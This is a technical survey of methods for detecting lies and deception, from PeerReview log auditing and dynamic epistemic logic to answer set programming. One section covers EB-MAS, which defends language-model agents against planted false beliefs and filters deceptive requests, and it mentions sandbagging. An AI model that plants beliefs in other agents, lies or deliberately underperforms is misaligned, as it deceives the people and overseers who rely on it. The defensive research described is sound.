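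In the paper's example of an ambiguous fault, nodes F and H should each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D should send their sum to K. K receives 23, so at least one of F, H and D is faulty. If K suspects only D, the fault is ambiguous, because F may have sent 18 and D may have added correctly. If K suspects all three, it becomes a commission fault, and a detector can identify a faulty node. PeerReview would do so by checking D's log, which must include the signed numbers from F and H.

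To prove that no method can detect non-observable faults, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use the same argument as in the two-sellers example. They describe two histories that look identical to the nodes in C, one in which a node in S is faulty and one in which every node is correct.

Omission faults take more messages to detect than commission faults, because a missing message can always arrive late and clear the suspected node. If up to f of the |N| nodes in a network may be faulty, and f + 2 < |N|, the best possible detector needs f + 2 messages from correct nodes for each original message in the worst case for commission faults, and 3f + 4 for omission faults. For f = 3, these figures are 5 and 13. If the correct nodes must also agree on which node to accuse of an omission, and more than about half of all nodes may be faulty, the figure rises to (|N| − 1)², or 361 in a network of 20 nodes.

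### How many lies this catches

PeerReview can catch a lie when the speaker learned the truth from a logged message. In one ePOST experiment, three nodes held all the readily available copies of a stored item but denied that it existed when asked for it. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. The case of the seller's altered program is similar, because the program received a delivery note for laminate and then answered "oak".

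Even then, an exposed node has not necessarily lied, so PeerReview is unsound as a lie detector. A node that lost the item in a disk failure would also give a wrong answer, and the replay would expose it. Haeberlen and colleagues found several bugs in ePOST this way. The bugs depended on the exact timing of events, so they appeared in either the original run or the replay but not both, and PeerReview reported the mismatch although nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

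It also misses a consistent false report about something only the sender saw. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. An inspector could likewise visit the flat alone, see laminate and type "oak" into his program. The log then shows "oak" as the input, the program correctly sends "oak" to everyone, and the replay matches the log. Only outside evidence can reveal the lie, such as a second inspection or, for the weather station, readings from other stations nearby.

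Misleading truths and silence also go undetected unless the protocol forbids them. In a storage network that lets users declare how much space they will contribute, a freeloader who declares zero has broken no rule, so PeerReview can't expose him.

Privacy also limits the method. Any node may audit another node's state, so the method's designers advise leaving sensitive data out of the part that witnesses check. A negotiating agent's lowest acceptable price is sensitive, and it is probably what the agent has most reason to lie about. If the price is left out, witnesses can't tell whether the agent was sincere when it said "I can't go below €300,000."

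### Replaying a language model

A language-model agent usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability. It therefore violates the assumption of determinism, and the guarantee of accuracy no longer holds. An honest agent asked the same question twice might answer "solid oak" and then "it's an oak floor". PeerReview treats any difference between log and replay as proof of a fault, so it would expose the honest agent as faulty.

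PeerReview handles ordinary random-number generators by saving the seed, which determines the whole random sequence, in the snapshot. The same could work for a language model if the witness had the seed, the exact prompt, the model's weights and software that reproduces its calculations exactly. Even a tiny rounding difference could change one word and then everything after it. Many agents also use another company's model, whose weights the witness can't obtain. The log could record that model's replies as outside inputs, like a weather station's readings, but a replay would then check only the code around the model.

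A perfect replay would still help catch an operator who secretly changed the prompt or edited the model's answer. But it wouldn't show that the answer was honest. If the model tends to lie in a given situation, an exact copy with the same seed will tell the same lie, and the witness will find that the two answers match.

### Auditable belief updates

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording why a language-model agent changed its mind. In the proposed system, EB-MAS, a "belief" is an entry in an external record that guides what the agent does. The paper does not claim that this entry matches a belief inside the model. Each entry holds the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the source's reliability and a score for the belief's vulnerability to manipulation.

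An incoming message can change the record only in three stages. First, a language model extracts the claim and its evidence and proposes an update. The system then checks the sender, timestamps, signatures and origin of the evidence. If ten agents repeat the seller's brochure, it should trace them all to one source. At the last stage it accepts, reduces, holds back or rejects the update. For a change in the strength of a belief, the largest change it allows is

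B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u the uncertainty about the claim, r the degree to which the message relies on pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η a scale factor. With η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If the seller's message would raise the buyer's agent's belief in oak by 0.6, the system raises it by only 0.2. Updates with evidence below a minimum quality don't go through at all.

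The system stores the evidence, the checks and the decision. An auditor could use these to find out which message persuaded the buyer's agent that the floor was oak, whether sources that seemed separate were independent, and whether the system followed its own rules. The last stage is ordinary arithmetic, so a witness could recompute it from the stored values. The language model's work in the first stage would be harder to recompute.

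An auditor who can read the seller's record could also compare it with his messages. If the record lists "laminate", backed by the invoice, but he wrote "oak" in a message, the mismatch would be evidence of a lie. Li and colleagues did not test this use, and it would have the same weakness as MABLE's belief lists, because nothing guarantees that the model acts on what the record contains.

The researchers did test a prototype as protection for the receiver. In one experiment, an agent running GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, faced 240 attempts to plant unsupported beliefs over four rounds of messages. Without protection, it adopted 74 of them. A list of trusted sources cut this to 24, and the full system cut it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and for the gradual build-up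 of belief, the number returned to 74. However, they had designed the attacks around the weaknesses these checks address, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would stop other kinds of attacks.

Another experiment came closer to detecting deception by the agent itself. The researchers gave a model that handles both text and images 1,013 deceptive requests, and an automatic judge rated 67.9% of its responses unsafe. The prototype's filter reduced that to 8.2% but wrongly blocked 2.5% of 1,013 harmless cases. A simpler filter based on a language model's judgment reduced it to 3.7% but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases. The judge agreed with a second automatic judge 82% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Neither judge had independent evidence of what the model believed, so the experiment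 does not measure how many lies the filter catches.

Li and colleagues leave tests with forged evidence trails and corrupted source registries to future work, and they treat the truthfulness of sources as a separate problem. The buyer's agent could therefore record a false report as a well-supported belief if it came from a normally reliable inspector, with a valid signature and no sign of pressure.

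## Lies in dynamic epistemic logic

Whether a receiver accepts a false report depends partly on what she already believes about the subject and the sender. Dynamic epistemic logic makes this precise by treating a message as an operation that changes what each agent believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, the logic of knowledge dates from the 1960s and the logic of changing knowledge from the late 1980s, and puzzles and paradoxes motivated much of the work. When extended to cover lies, the logic can be used to calculate what a receiver will believe after a lie and whether she will notice it.

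### One message and two worlds

A possible-worlds model consists of a set of worlds, the facts that hold in each, and a set of arrows for each agent. If the buyer has an arrow from world w to world v, then in w she considers v possible. In w, an agent believes whatever holds in every world its arrows from w lead to.

Two worlds, Oak and Laminate, are enough to start modelling the flat. The seller knows what the floor is made of, the buyer doesn't, and both are aware of this. The seller's arrows therefore lead from each world only to itself, while the buyer's lead from each world to both.

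The seller now says "oak". If the buyer trusts him, she stops considering any world in which he doesn't believe it, so all her arrows into Laminate disappear.

| Real world | Seller's arrows lead to | Buyer's arrows before | Buyer's arrows after "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Oak | Oak and Laminate | Oak |
| Laminate | Laminate | Oak and Laminate | Oak |

If the real world is Oak, the seller told the truth and the buyer now has a true belief. If it is Laminate, he lied. He still believes the floor is laminate, while she believes that it is oak and that he believes so too. The message changes the arrows in the same way in both cases. Afterwards the buyer considers only Oak possible, so she cannot tell from her beliefs which case she is in.

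### Agent announcement logic

The rule for removing arrows comes from agent announcement logic, which Hans van Ditmarsch developed in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* for speakers and listeners who are both part of the model. When agent i announces p, there are three possible preconditions:

- i is truthful if B_i p.
- i is lying if B_i ¬p.
- i is bluffing if ¬(B_i p ∨ B_i ¬p), meaning that i has no view about p.

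Sakama and colleagues call bluffing "bullshit". The logic leaves out intention, so a joke that the speaker believes is false also counts as a lie.

All three kinds of announcement have the same effect on the model. Write R_i and R_j for the arrows of speaker and listener, S for the set of worlds, and ⟦B_i p⟧ for the worlds in which i believes p. The new arrows are

R′_i = R_i and R′_j = R_j ∩ (S × ⟦B_i p⟧)

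The speaker's arrows stay as they were, and the listener keeps only those that lead to a world where the speaker believes p. An axiom expresses the result for the listener. If [lie_i p]ψ means that ψ holds after i lies that p, and [truth_i p]ψ means the same for a truthful announcement, then

[lie_i p]B_j ψ ↔ (B_i ¬p → B_j [truth_i p]ψ)

In other words, the listener ends up believing whatever she would expect to be true if the speaker had been truthful.

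An older, simpler version of the logic leaves the speaker out of the model and assumes he knows everything. In that version, a lie is just a false announcement. Van Ditmarsch compares the speaker to a god or a devil, and notes that the devil can lie but can't bluff, because he is never uncertain. This version doesn't work for the seller's lie. If we represent it as an outsider falsely announcing "the seller believes the floor is oak", the seller hears the announcement too, and his own beliefs become contradictory.

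The wording of a message can also change how the logic classifies it. A seller who has no idea what the floor is made of is bluffing if he says "it's oak", but lying if he says "I believe it's oak", because he knows he has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch would prefer to call both of these bluffing, and gives a procedure for rewriting any announcement without the outer "I believe". A program that treats lies and bluffs differently would need to apply this procedure before classifying a message.

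### Three kinds of listener

The listener described so far is credulous. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this credulity with a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk he has $800. She can see the true figure on her screen, but she assumes the computer is wrong and pays him.

If none of a credulous listener's arrows lead to a world that fits the message, she loses them all. She then believes every statement, including contradictions, because no world is left in which a statement could be false. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues prove in *On the Logic of Lying* that, if the speaker is an all-knowing outsider, a listener's beliefs collapse in this way exactly when she already believed the opposite of the announcement.

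When the speaker is part of the model, the condition is slightly different. By the rule for R′_j, the buyer's beliefs become inconsistent if she already believes that the seller doesn't believe what he is saying. If she is instead sure the floor is laminate but thinks he may have misread the papers, she considers a third world possible, in which the floor is laminate and he believes it is oak. That world remains possible after the message, so she concludes that he is honestly mistaken, even if he is lying. As long as her beliefs remain consistent, a credulous listener therefore never concludes that a speaker is lying.

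A sceptical listener ignores any message she already believes is false. She considers it possible that the speaker was truthful, lying or bluffing, unless her other beliefs rule out some of these. If the buyer is sure that the floor is laminate and that the seller knows it, she concludes that he lied. If she thinks he may have misread the papers, she can't tell whether he lied or made a mistake. A message she rejects can still change her beliefs about other people, since another customer may have believed it.

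The third kind of listener ranks worlds by plausibility and believes what holds in the most plausible ones. A message can change the ranking without ruling out any world. In van Ditmarsch's version, the listener considers it most plausible that the speaker is truthful, less plausible that he is bluffing, and least plausible that he is lying. This ranking of the messages takes priority over her earlier ranking of the worlds. If she thought laminate somewhat more plausible than oak and the seller says "oak", she comes to believe it is oak but still allows that he may have lied.

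The three listeners also differ when a speaker contradicts himself, which the logic BIC could not represent. Suppose the floor is laminate, everyone knows that the seller has known this material all along, and the buyer starts with no view. The seller says "oak" on Monday and "laminate" on Tuesday. Applying the three sets of rules gives these results:

| Listener | After Monday's "oak" | After Tuesday's "laminate" |
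|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes oak | Believes everything, including contradictions |
| Sceptical | Believes oak | Still believes oak and concludes that Tuesday's message was a lie |
| Ranks by plausibility | Believes oak but allows for a lie | Believes laminate and concludes that Monday's message was a lie |

The last two listeners have heard the same messages and can be sure that one of them was a lie, but they have no evidence about which, and they accuse the seller of different lies. The listener who ranks by plausibility is right, but only because the seller happened to lie first. If he had told the truth on Monday and lied on Tuesday, the sceptic would have been right.

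### Telling a lie from an error

In all these models, a message looks suspicious only if it conflicts with the listener's existing beliefs. Even then, as van Ditmarsch says, a listener whose beliefs may be wrong can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. She may be wrong about both the floor and what the seller believes. The logic can only derive her verdict from her earlier opinion of him.

Suppose the buyer accepts the seller's message "oak", then lifts a board and finds laminate. Either the seller lied or he was mistaken. Because the buyer ranks truthful messages as more plausible than lies, she concludes that he was mistaken, even if she had previously thought a mistake very unlikely. If the model's designer had ranked lies as more plausible, she would conclude from the same evidence that he lied.

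There is an exception when part of the situation is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Van Ditmarsch's example is a riddle in which Anne and Bill are each secretly told a natural number (0 is allowed), and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

Suppose Anne begins by saying "I know your number." This could be true only if she had 0, because Bill would then have to have 1. Bill has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4 and that in either case she can't know his number. Because the rules are common knowledge, she can't be mistaken about whether she knows it, so Bill knows that she is lying.

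If Bill had 1, he would consider it possible that Anne has 0, and would believe her. A sceptical Bill is a sound detector for this first message, because he never accuses Anne when she is telling the truth. He is also nearly complete, since he misses her lie only when she has 2 and he has 1.

The lie also gives Bill a clue to Anne's number. If she had 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5 and that he wouldn't believe her either way. If she had 2, she could have hoped that he had 1. So if she was trying to fool him, she probably has 2.

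In a second version, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. Her statement has ruled out that she has 0, so if he had 1, he would indeed know that she has 2. She believes him, concludes that he has 1, and announces that she now knows his number. She is wrong, but Bill can tell that she is honestly mistaken rather than lying, because he knows which false belief his lie gave her. He also learns from her answer that she has 2, since she wouldn't have believed him if she had 4, so his claim to know her number has become true.

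Bill gets these results by reasoning about what Anne believes he believes. Few conversations outside games and fixed protocols have rules that support such reasoning. A flat viewing could nearly support it if the buyer watched the seller read the laminate invoice and the seller noticed her watching.

### Liar's Dice and repeated messages

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also study a setting in which everyone expects lies, a simplified game of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Two players each stake one euro. Player a tosses the coin and looks at it in secret. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds a euro, and player b must either pass or challenge. If he passes, she wins one euro from him. If he challenges, he adds a euro too. She then wins two euros if the coin shows heads and loses two if it shows tails.

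If the coin shows tails and a says so, she loses one euro. If she lies and b passes with probability q, she expects q − 2(1 − q), which equals −1 when q = 1/3. Player b loses one euro by passing. If a share x of a's "heads" calls are lies, he expects 2x − 2(1 − x) from a challenge, which equals −1 when x = 1/4. She reaches that share by lying one third of the time when the coin shows tails. At these rates neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

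Player a then wins a third of a euro per round on average. She benefits because b has to allow for lies. If he could be certain that she never lied, he would pass every time she said "heads", and she would average zero. The chapter says that honest play would earn her only a sixth against b's best strategy, but the figure calculated from its payoff table is a third, the same as she earns by lying at the ideal rate.

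Agent b is a poor lie detector. He challenges two thirds of her lies and two thirds of her true calls, so his recall is 67% but his precision is only 25%. He can't do better on a single toss, because nothing he sees depends on whether she is lying.

Each challenge reveals the coin, so over many rounds he can estimate how often she lies. If 40% of her "heads" calls turned out to be lies, he should challenge every time, losing 40 cents on average instead of a euro. He would still have no evidence about any particular call. Agent announcement logic doesn't represent this kind of learning. Van Ditmarsch suggests adding message histories so that agents can adapt to the number of lies they have detected or suspect.

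The chapter's logical analysis of the game gives a different result from its payoff analysis. In the logical model, b's belief about the coin doesn't change when he hears "heads", so van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that nobody is misled and no real lying occurs. They accept that it could also be called attempted lying. That seems the better description, at least if a wants b to believe her, because a lie doesn't have to succeed. The call also gives b some information, since, given a's strategy, it raises the probability of heads from 50% to 75%. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues concede that their logic is too crude to show this and propose adding probabilities.

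It attributes the difference between public life and the game to the protocol listeners expect speakers to follow. People listening to a public statement usually assume that speakers should say only what is true, while the players assume that speakers should say whatever benefits them. A detector built on these models needs the sender's rule as an input.

### Sakama's account of deception

Sakama has used agent announcement logic to define deception by what the speaker believes beforehand and what the listener believes afterwards. Suppose p is false, i announces p to j, and j believes p as a result. Then there are three cases:

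- Deception by lying: i believed ¬p.
- Deception by bluffing: i had no view about p.
- Deception by truth-telling: i believed p.

The seller who trusted the previous owner's papers counts as a case of deception by truth-telling, because these basic definitions don't require intention. Sakama treats intentional deception as a further case. Most philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and on that view the honest seller has only passed on an error.

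Sakama later restated the account in a logic of cause and effect, which links an utterance to what the hearer believes at the next moment and supplies the logic of "causes" missing from the 2014 paper. His restatement adds deception by omission and covers indirect deception, in which false information passes from person to person. For example, the seller may lie to a letting agent, who repeats the claim to the buyer in good faith. A detector that checked only whether the agent was sincere would correctly find no lie, even though the buyer was deceived.

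The victim can't apply these definitions while she is deceived. To recognise that she has been deceived about the floor, the buyer would have to believe both that it is oak and that it is not. Only an outsider who knows the facts and both parties' beliefs can identify the deception while it lasts.

### What a computer can check

The logic does give a designer a way to test a listener in advance. For a plain fact p, the formula

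[lie_i p](B_j B_i ¬p ∧ ¬B_j ⊥)

means that after i's lie, j believes that i believes p is false, and j's own beliefs are still consistent (⊥ stands for a contradiction). The second part is necessary because a listener whose beliefs have collapsed believes everything, including that the speaker lied. A model checker can test the formula in every world of a given model. If it holds in all of them, the listener is complete for lies about p in that setting. A similar formula for truthful announcements and bluffs tests soundness, by checking that she never reaches the same conclusion when the speaker hasn't lied. Wooldridge and colleagues' MABLE checks whether a sender conforms to the rules, whereas this procedure checks whether a receiver would notice if the sender didn't.

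Model checking for public announcements takes polynomial time, although van Ditmarsch described the complexity of model checking for his logics as unclear. The program finds the worlds where the announcement meets its precondition, removes arrows, and evaluates the rest of the formula in the new model. The new model is never larger than the old one, and the program evaluates each part of the formula in only one model. The running time therefore grows roughly with the length of the formula times the size of the model.

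General action models are harder. An action model lists the events that may have happened, each with its precondition, and shows which events each agent can tell apart. Updating an epistemic model means pairing every world with every event that could happen in it. A public message to a sceptical listener can be truthful, a lie or a bluff, and she may or may not already believe the opposite, which gives six possible events. Exactly one of them fits each world, so the update doesn't change the number of worlds.

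Private messages can increase the number of worlds. If the insurer can't tell whether the seller has written to the buyer, the model needs one event for the message and another for nothing happening, and both may be possible in the same world. Each such message can double the number of worlds, so 30 of them can multiply it by about a billion. Model checking for general action models is PSPACE-complete. A program can keep its memory use reasonable by not storing all the worlds at once, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

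Van Ditmarsch and colleagues traced a round of the coin game with the model checker DEMO, which one of them, Floor Sietsma, had extended to handle changing facts and stored numbers such as the stakes. DEMO lists every world explicitly, which becomes impractical when there are many independent facts. Malvin Gattinger's model checker SMCDEL reduces this problem by representing sets of worlds as compact Boolean formulas.

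All these tools need someone to write a starting model. For a card game or a fixed protocol, the rules supply most of it. In the example of the flat, the designer has to decide in advance whether the buyer thinks the seller could be mistaken, and that decision can determine whether she accuses him. Van Ditmarsch lists other things his models leave out, including degrees of confidence, garbled messages, and speakers who contradict themselves without noticing, all of which a language-model agent may show.

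## Checking statements against observed actions with logic programs

In dynamic epistemic logic, a listener judges a message by what she already believes, and the model's designer has to write those beliefs down in advance. *Using Logic Programming to Detect Deception on the Basis of Actions* (2006), a two-page paper by James Jones of Angelo State University, instead proposes having a program work out what to believe from what agents do. Heidenreich later cited it as the only work on detection.

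Jones's program describes agents, their relationships and their actions. For each action it lists what must be true beforehand, what follows, and which other actions must or can't happen at the same time. The program uses these rules to predict what should happen next, and treats a later observation that doesn't match the prediction as a sign of deception. In the flat example, a seller who promises to lay an oak floor should order oak boards, so a delivery of laminate would be a mismatch. When the facts are uncertain, the program can keep several versions of the world and reason about each.

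Jones's program reasons about one simple espionage scenario. He wrote that it still had to handle more varied situations and needed much more common-sense knowledge. Later that year, Jones, Joshi and colleagues (2006) applied the approach to a children's mystery in *Who Stole the Bat?*, and their software identified the suspects and the right culprit. This was an easy test, because the writer of a mystery makes sure that the clues fit one culprit. Outside stories, predictions can also fail when no one has lied, for example because the supplier ran out of oak.

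Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2016) published a much more complete method in *Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming*. They did not cite Jones, who had used the same kind of logic program, and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their work was completely new in logic programming. Heidenreich's review, published the same year, does not mention their method.

### Answer sets and defaults

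Answer set programming is a way of writing rules for what a reasoner should believe. Here is a small program about the flat:

- listing.
- laminate ← invoice.
- oak ← listing, not laminate.

The first line states the fact that a sales listing describes the floor as oak. By the second line, the reasoner believes "laminate" if there is an invoice for laminate. By the third, it believes "oak" if there is a listing and nothing makes it believe "laminate". *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) reads "not p" as "the agent is not made to believe p". This is weaker than ¬p, which means that p is false, just as ¬B_i p is weaker than B_i ¬p.

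An answer set is a set of beliefs that the rules support. The test for a candidate set S deletes every rule that contains "not a" for some a in S, then removes the "not" conditions from the other rules. S is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the remaining rules. For S = {listing, oak}, the third rule becomes oak ← listing, and the smallest set is {listing, oak}, so S is an answer set. The set {listing, laminate} is not, because the rules cannot derive "laminate" without an invoice.

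If the invoice turns up, the only answer set becomes {listing, invoice, laminate}, and the buyer no longer believes "oak". In ordinary logic, new information never cancels an earlier conclusion, but here it can because the third rule is a default, which normally holds but allows exceptions. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) distinguishes strong exceptions, which establish the opposite of the default's conclusion, from weak ones, which only stop the default from applying. The invoice is a strong exception. Learning that the listing describes another flat would be a weak one, since the buyer would lose her reason to believe "oak" without gaining a reason to believe "laminate".

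A program can also have several answer sets, or none. The two rules oak ← not laminate and laminate ← not oak form a program with two answer sets, {oak} and {laminate}. A program entails a statement only if every answer set contains it, so this program entails neither oak nor laminate.

### The observer's knowledge base

In the 2016 framework, an observer judges statements using a knowledge base with four kinds of entry:

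- observed(p, s): p was true at time step s.
- rule(r, p, conditions): whenever the conditions hold, p holds.
- default(d, p, conditions): normally, if the conditions hold, p holds.
- prefer(d₂, d₁, conditions): if the conditions hold, default d₂ takes priority over default d₁.

The observer can also record actions. An observed action counts as evidence that everything it requires was true when it happened and that its effects were true one step later.

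Son and colleagues combine these entries using two principles. The first, which they call optimistic, is that the most recent observation reflects the true state of the world. An observation therefore remains in force until someone observes the opposite. (The printed rule makes this change one step too late, so that p and ¬p both hold at the step when the contrary observation arrives. Replacing one "<" with "≤" repairs it.)

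Under the second, sceptical principle, the program accepts neither of two conflicting conclusions if the evidence supports both. To apply this principle, the program checks each default whose conditions hold. A default is defeated if the opposite of its conclusion already holds, or if a preferred default supports that opposite. It is blocked if another default supports the opposite and is not itself defeated. The program draws a default's conclusion only if the default is neither defeated nor blocked.

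Write h(p, t) for "p holds at step t". If an agent states p at step s, the verdict at any step t from s onwards is

- true if every answer set contains h(p, t),
- false if every answer set contains h(¬p, t),
- unknown otherwise.

A solver, the program that finds answer sets, can determine in two calls whether a verdict such as "false" applies. The first call adds a constraint that discards every answer set containing the verdict. If none is left, either all of them contained the verdict or the logic program had no answer sets. The second call keeps only the answer sets containing the verdict, and finding one shows that the logic program does have answer sets.

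### John's family

The paper's main example is a student called John, who says when the observer first meets him that his family is poor. Later, the observer learns that he attends an expensive college, and later still that he has a full scholarship because of financial hardship. The knowledge base has two defaults:

- d₁: students at the expensive college normally don't come from poor families.
- d₂: students with a hardship scholarship normally do.

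| Step | New observation | What the defaults support | Verdict on "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Unknown |
| 1 | John attends the college | Not poor, by d₁ | False |
| 2 | John has the scholarship | Not poor by d₁, poor by d₂ | Unknown |
| 2, if the observer prefers d₂ | The same | Poor, because d₂ defeats d₁ | True |

Without a preference, the scholarship works like a weak exception to d₁, because it removes the verdict "false" but does not establish that John is poor. With the preference, it works like a strong exception.

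The program uses John's statement only to decide which question to ask, not as evidence for any of these conclusions.

At step 2, without a preference, the paper's rules give three answer sets: one in which John's family is poor, one in which it isn't, and one that leaves the matter open. The paper incorrectly says that no answer set contains either conclusion. The verdict is still "unknown", because neither conclusion is in all three answer sets. A 2020 paper by the same four researchers describes the step correctly.

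The mistake affects the implementation, though. Both papers include a rule that derives "unknown" in any answer set that contains neither conclusion, and say that the solver can use this rule to determine whether the verdict is unknown. For John at step 2, only one of the three answer sets contains "unknown", so the test fails on the papers' own example. A programmer should instead test for "true" and "false" separately and return "unknown" if both fail.

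Son and colleagues also define a more trusting observer, who accepts a statement if no answer set contains its opposite. She believes John at step 0 and disbelieves him at step 1. The paper says she believes him again at step 2, but one of the three answer sets contains "not poor", so her verdict should be "unknown".

The paper opens with a hoax that the trusting observer would have believed. An Australian man posted a picture of a passport bearing a rude-sounding name and claimed that a social network had locked him out because of it. The BBC and Sky News reported the claim as true, even though requests for an interview had been refused. The sceptical observer would have returned "unknown" and waited for verification.

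### Working out what to check next

An observer whose verdict is "unknown" wants to know what evidence could settle the question. Son and colleagues call a set of observations a supporter of a statement if adding them now would make the verdict "true", and a denial if it would make the verdict "false". A supporter or denial is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. Suppose the observer prefers d₂ and knows only that John attends the college. Then {John has the scholarship} is a minimal supporter of "poor", so she should ask about scholarships.

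The paper gives two ways to find these sets. The first lets the solver add hypothetical observations, requires the desired conclusion to hold, and minimises the number of observations. It can miss a minimal set that is larger than another minimal set. The second uses CR-Prolog, which adds rules that the solver may apply only if the program has no answer set without them. Son and colleagues say that this method finds every minimal set.

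Both methods look for one answer set in which the conclusion holds, but the definition requires it to hold in every answer set. When the conflict between John's two defaults is unresolved, both methods would return the empty set as a supporter of "poor", wrongly implying that the observer needs no more evidence. A separate entailment check on each proposed set would catch this error.

### Detecting a man-in-the-middle attack

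The paper applies the framework to attacks in which someone secretly intercepts and alters the messages between two machines. It bases these attacks on Stuxnet, malware that targeted industrial controllers in Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges until they broke, while replaying old sensor readings so that everything looked normal.

In the simplified version, a controller should switch off a motor if its sensor reports overheating. An attacker replaces every reading with "not overheating". A thermostat in the same room, which has no connection to the motor, sounds an alert when the room is above 90°F (32°C). The knowledge base contains:

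- d₁: if the alert sounds, the room is normally hot.
- d₂: in a cold season, the room is normally not hot. The observer prefers d₂ to d₁.
- r₁: winter is a cold season.
- d₃: if the alert sounds and the room is not hot, the motor is normally overheating.

At step 1 the alert sounds, and the program derives by d₁ that the room is hot. The paper gives the verdict on "not overheating" as "true", but under its main definition the verdict should be "unknown", because nothing in the knowledge base supports "not overheating". Only the trusting observer accepts the reading.

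At step 2 the program receives the information that it is winter. It now concludes from r₁ and d₂ that the room isn't hot, so d₃ implies that the motor is overheating, and the sensor's statement is false. The method can expose an attack that neither the motor nor the controller could detect, because the evidence comes from a device that the attacker had no reason to tamper with. An attacker who knew about the thermostat could silence it as well.

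The paper gives {winter} as the minimal denial of the sensor's reading after step 1. Direct observation of an overheating motor would also be a minimal denial under the definition, but someone would have to inspect the motor, which is harder than checking a calendar.

Because the program carries observations forward to later steps, it treats the alert as still sounding at step 2. If the steps were months apart, an alert in August would count as evidence of overheating in December unless someone had recorded that it stopped.

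A broken sensor would produce the same verdict as an attack. This hardly matters for a motor, since an engineer wants to know about either, but it matters a great deal for a person, because an honest error would produce the same verdict as a lie.

### How hard the check is

Son and colleagues state no complexity result, but general results on answer set programming indicate roughly how hard the check is. *Backdoors to Tractable Answer-Set Programming* (2011) considers the problem of deciding whether a statement is in every answer set. This problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete for general programs, whose rules may have conclusions joined by "or". Most researchers think Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than the co-NP-complete problems in Wooldridge's conformance checks. If each rule has only one conclusion, as in the truthfulness framework, the problem is still co-NP-hard.

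To decide whether a default applies, the framework's rules also compare the number of its conditions that hold with the total number of its conditions. Counting can make the problem Π₂ᵖ-complete again, but *Properties of Answer Set Programming with Convex Generalized Atoms* (2013) reports that the problem stays in co-NP if the comparisons are convex. A comparison is convex if, whenever it is true for two sets of beliefs, one containing the other, it is also true for every set in between. The framework's comparison tests whether all the conditions hold, and it is convex because adding beliefs can't make it false. The framework's check therefore appears to be in co-NP.

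Each unresolved conflict like John's triples the number of answer sets, so 20 independent conflicts give about 3.5 billion. A good solver doesn't have to list them all. The paper's examples are much smaller, and none of these researchers has reported running the method on a large collection of real statements.

### When the verdict condemns an honest speaker

Son and colleagues' companion abstract, *An Answer Set Programming Framework for Reasoning About Truthfulness of Statements* (2016), concludes at step 1 that "John has lied to us". The program shows only that his statement conflicts with what the observer would normally expect. The knowledge base contains nothing about what John believes or intends. He may be telling the truth, as the scholarship later suggests, or he may be mistaken about his parents' finances.

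According to the abstract, judgments may not match the ground truth and can change as evidence arrives. That is reasonable for an observer who can wait for step 2, but if she refuses to deal with John at step 1, she may never hear about the scholarship.

How often this happens depends on the defaults, which the observer or the system's designer has to write. The 2016 paper calls them "the observer's own bias about the normal behavior of agents". A default doesn't specify a frequency, so "normally" may cover 99% of cases or 51%. Suppose the college has 1,000 students, of whom 200 come from poor families. All 200 say so, and 40 of the other 800 also claim to be poor, knowing this is false. Using only d₁, the program returns "false" for all 240. It finds every lie, but its precision is only 40/240, or about 17%, even though d₁ holds for 80% of the students.

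Wrong defaults also cause the program to miss lies. If a wealthy student at a cheap college says he is poor, the verdict is "unknown", and adding a default that students at cheap colleges are normally poor would change it to "true". Unlike a detector that returns only a score, though, the program lets John find out which default led to the verdict against him and dispute it.

Timing can also cause errors, because the verdict at step t depends on whether p holds at step t, even if the agent made the statement much earlier. If the seller truthfully says "the floor is oak" in May and replaces it with laminate in June, the program will classify his May statement as false from June onwards. This only matters for facts that can change, and for those the program would need to record which time a statement is about. Son and colleagues propose an extension for rules that connect different times, such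 as a rule that a student who fails an exam must wait a year to retake it, but they don't change how the verdict treats the time of the statement.

The paper also suggests using verdicts to rate an agent's reputation, for example as "excellent" if the ratio of truthful to untruthful statements is 99%. The printed rule divides true statements by false ones, so an agent with 99 true statements and 100 false ones would be rated excellent. The rule should divide by the total instead. Even with that correction, a poor student who often mentions his family would soon have a bad reputation if the program used only d₁.

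### Reasoning about what the speaker believed

*An Answer Set Programming Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Beliefs* (Balduccini, Gelfond and colleagues, 2020) revises the same group's framework to separate facts, which come from observations and actions, from beliefs, which come from rules and defaults. The verdicts become "believed to be true", "believed to be false" and "undecided", which describe John's case more accurately.

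Actions can provide stronger evidence than defaults. In one of the new examples, John buys a house near the university that only wealthy people can afford. The purchase requires that he isn't poor, so the program treats this as an observed fact. It overrides the default about scholarships, and the verdict on "poor" at step 2 becomes "believed to be false". This is close to Jones's idea of judging agents by what they do. The result depends on how well the designer has described the action, and the program is wrong about John again if a grandparent paid for the house.

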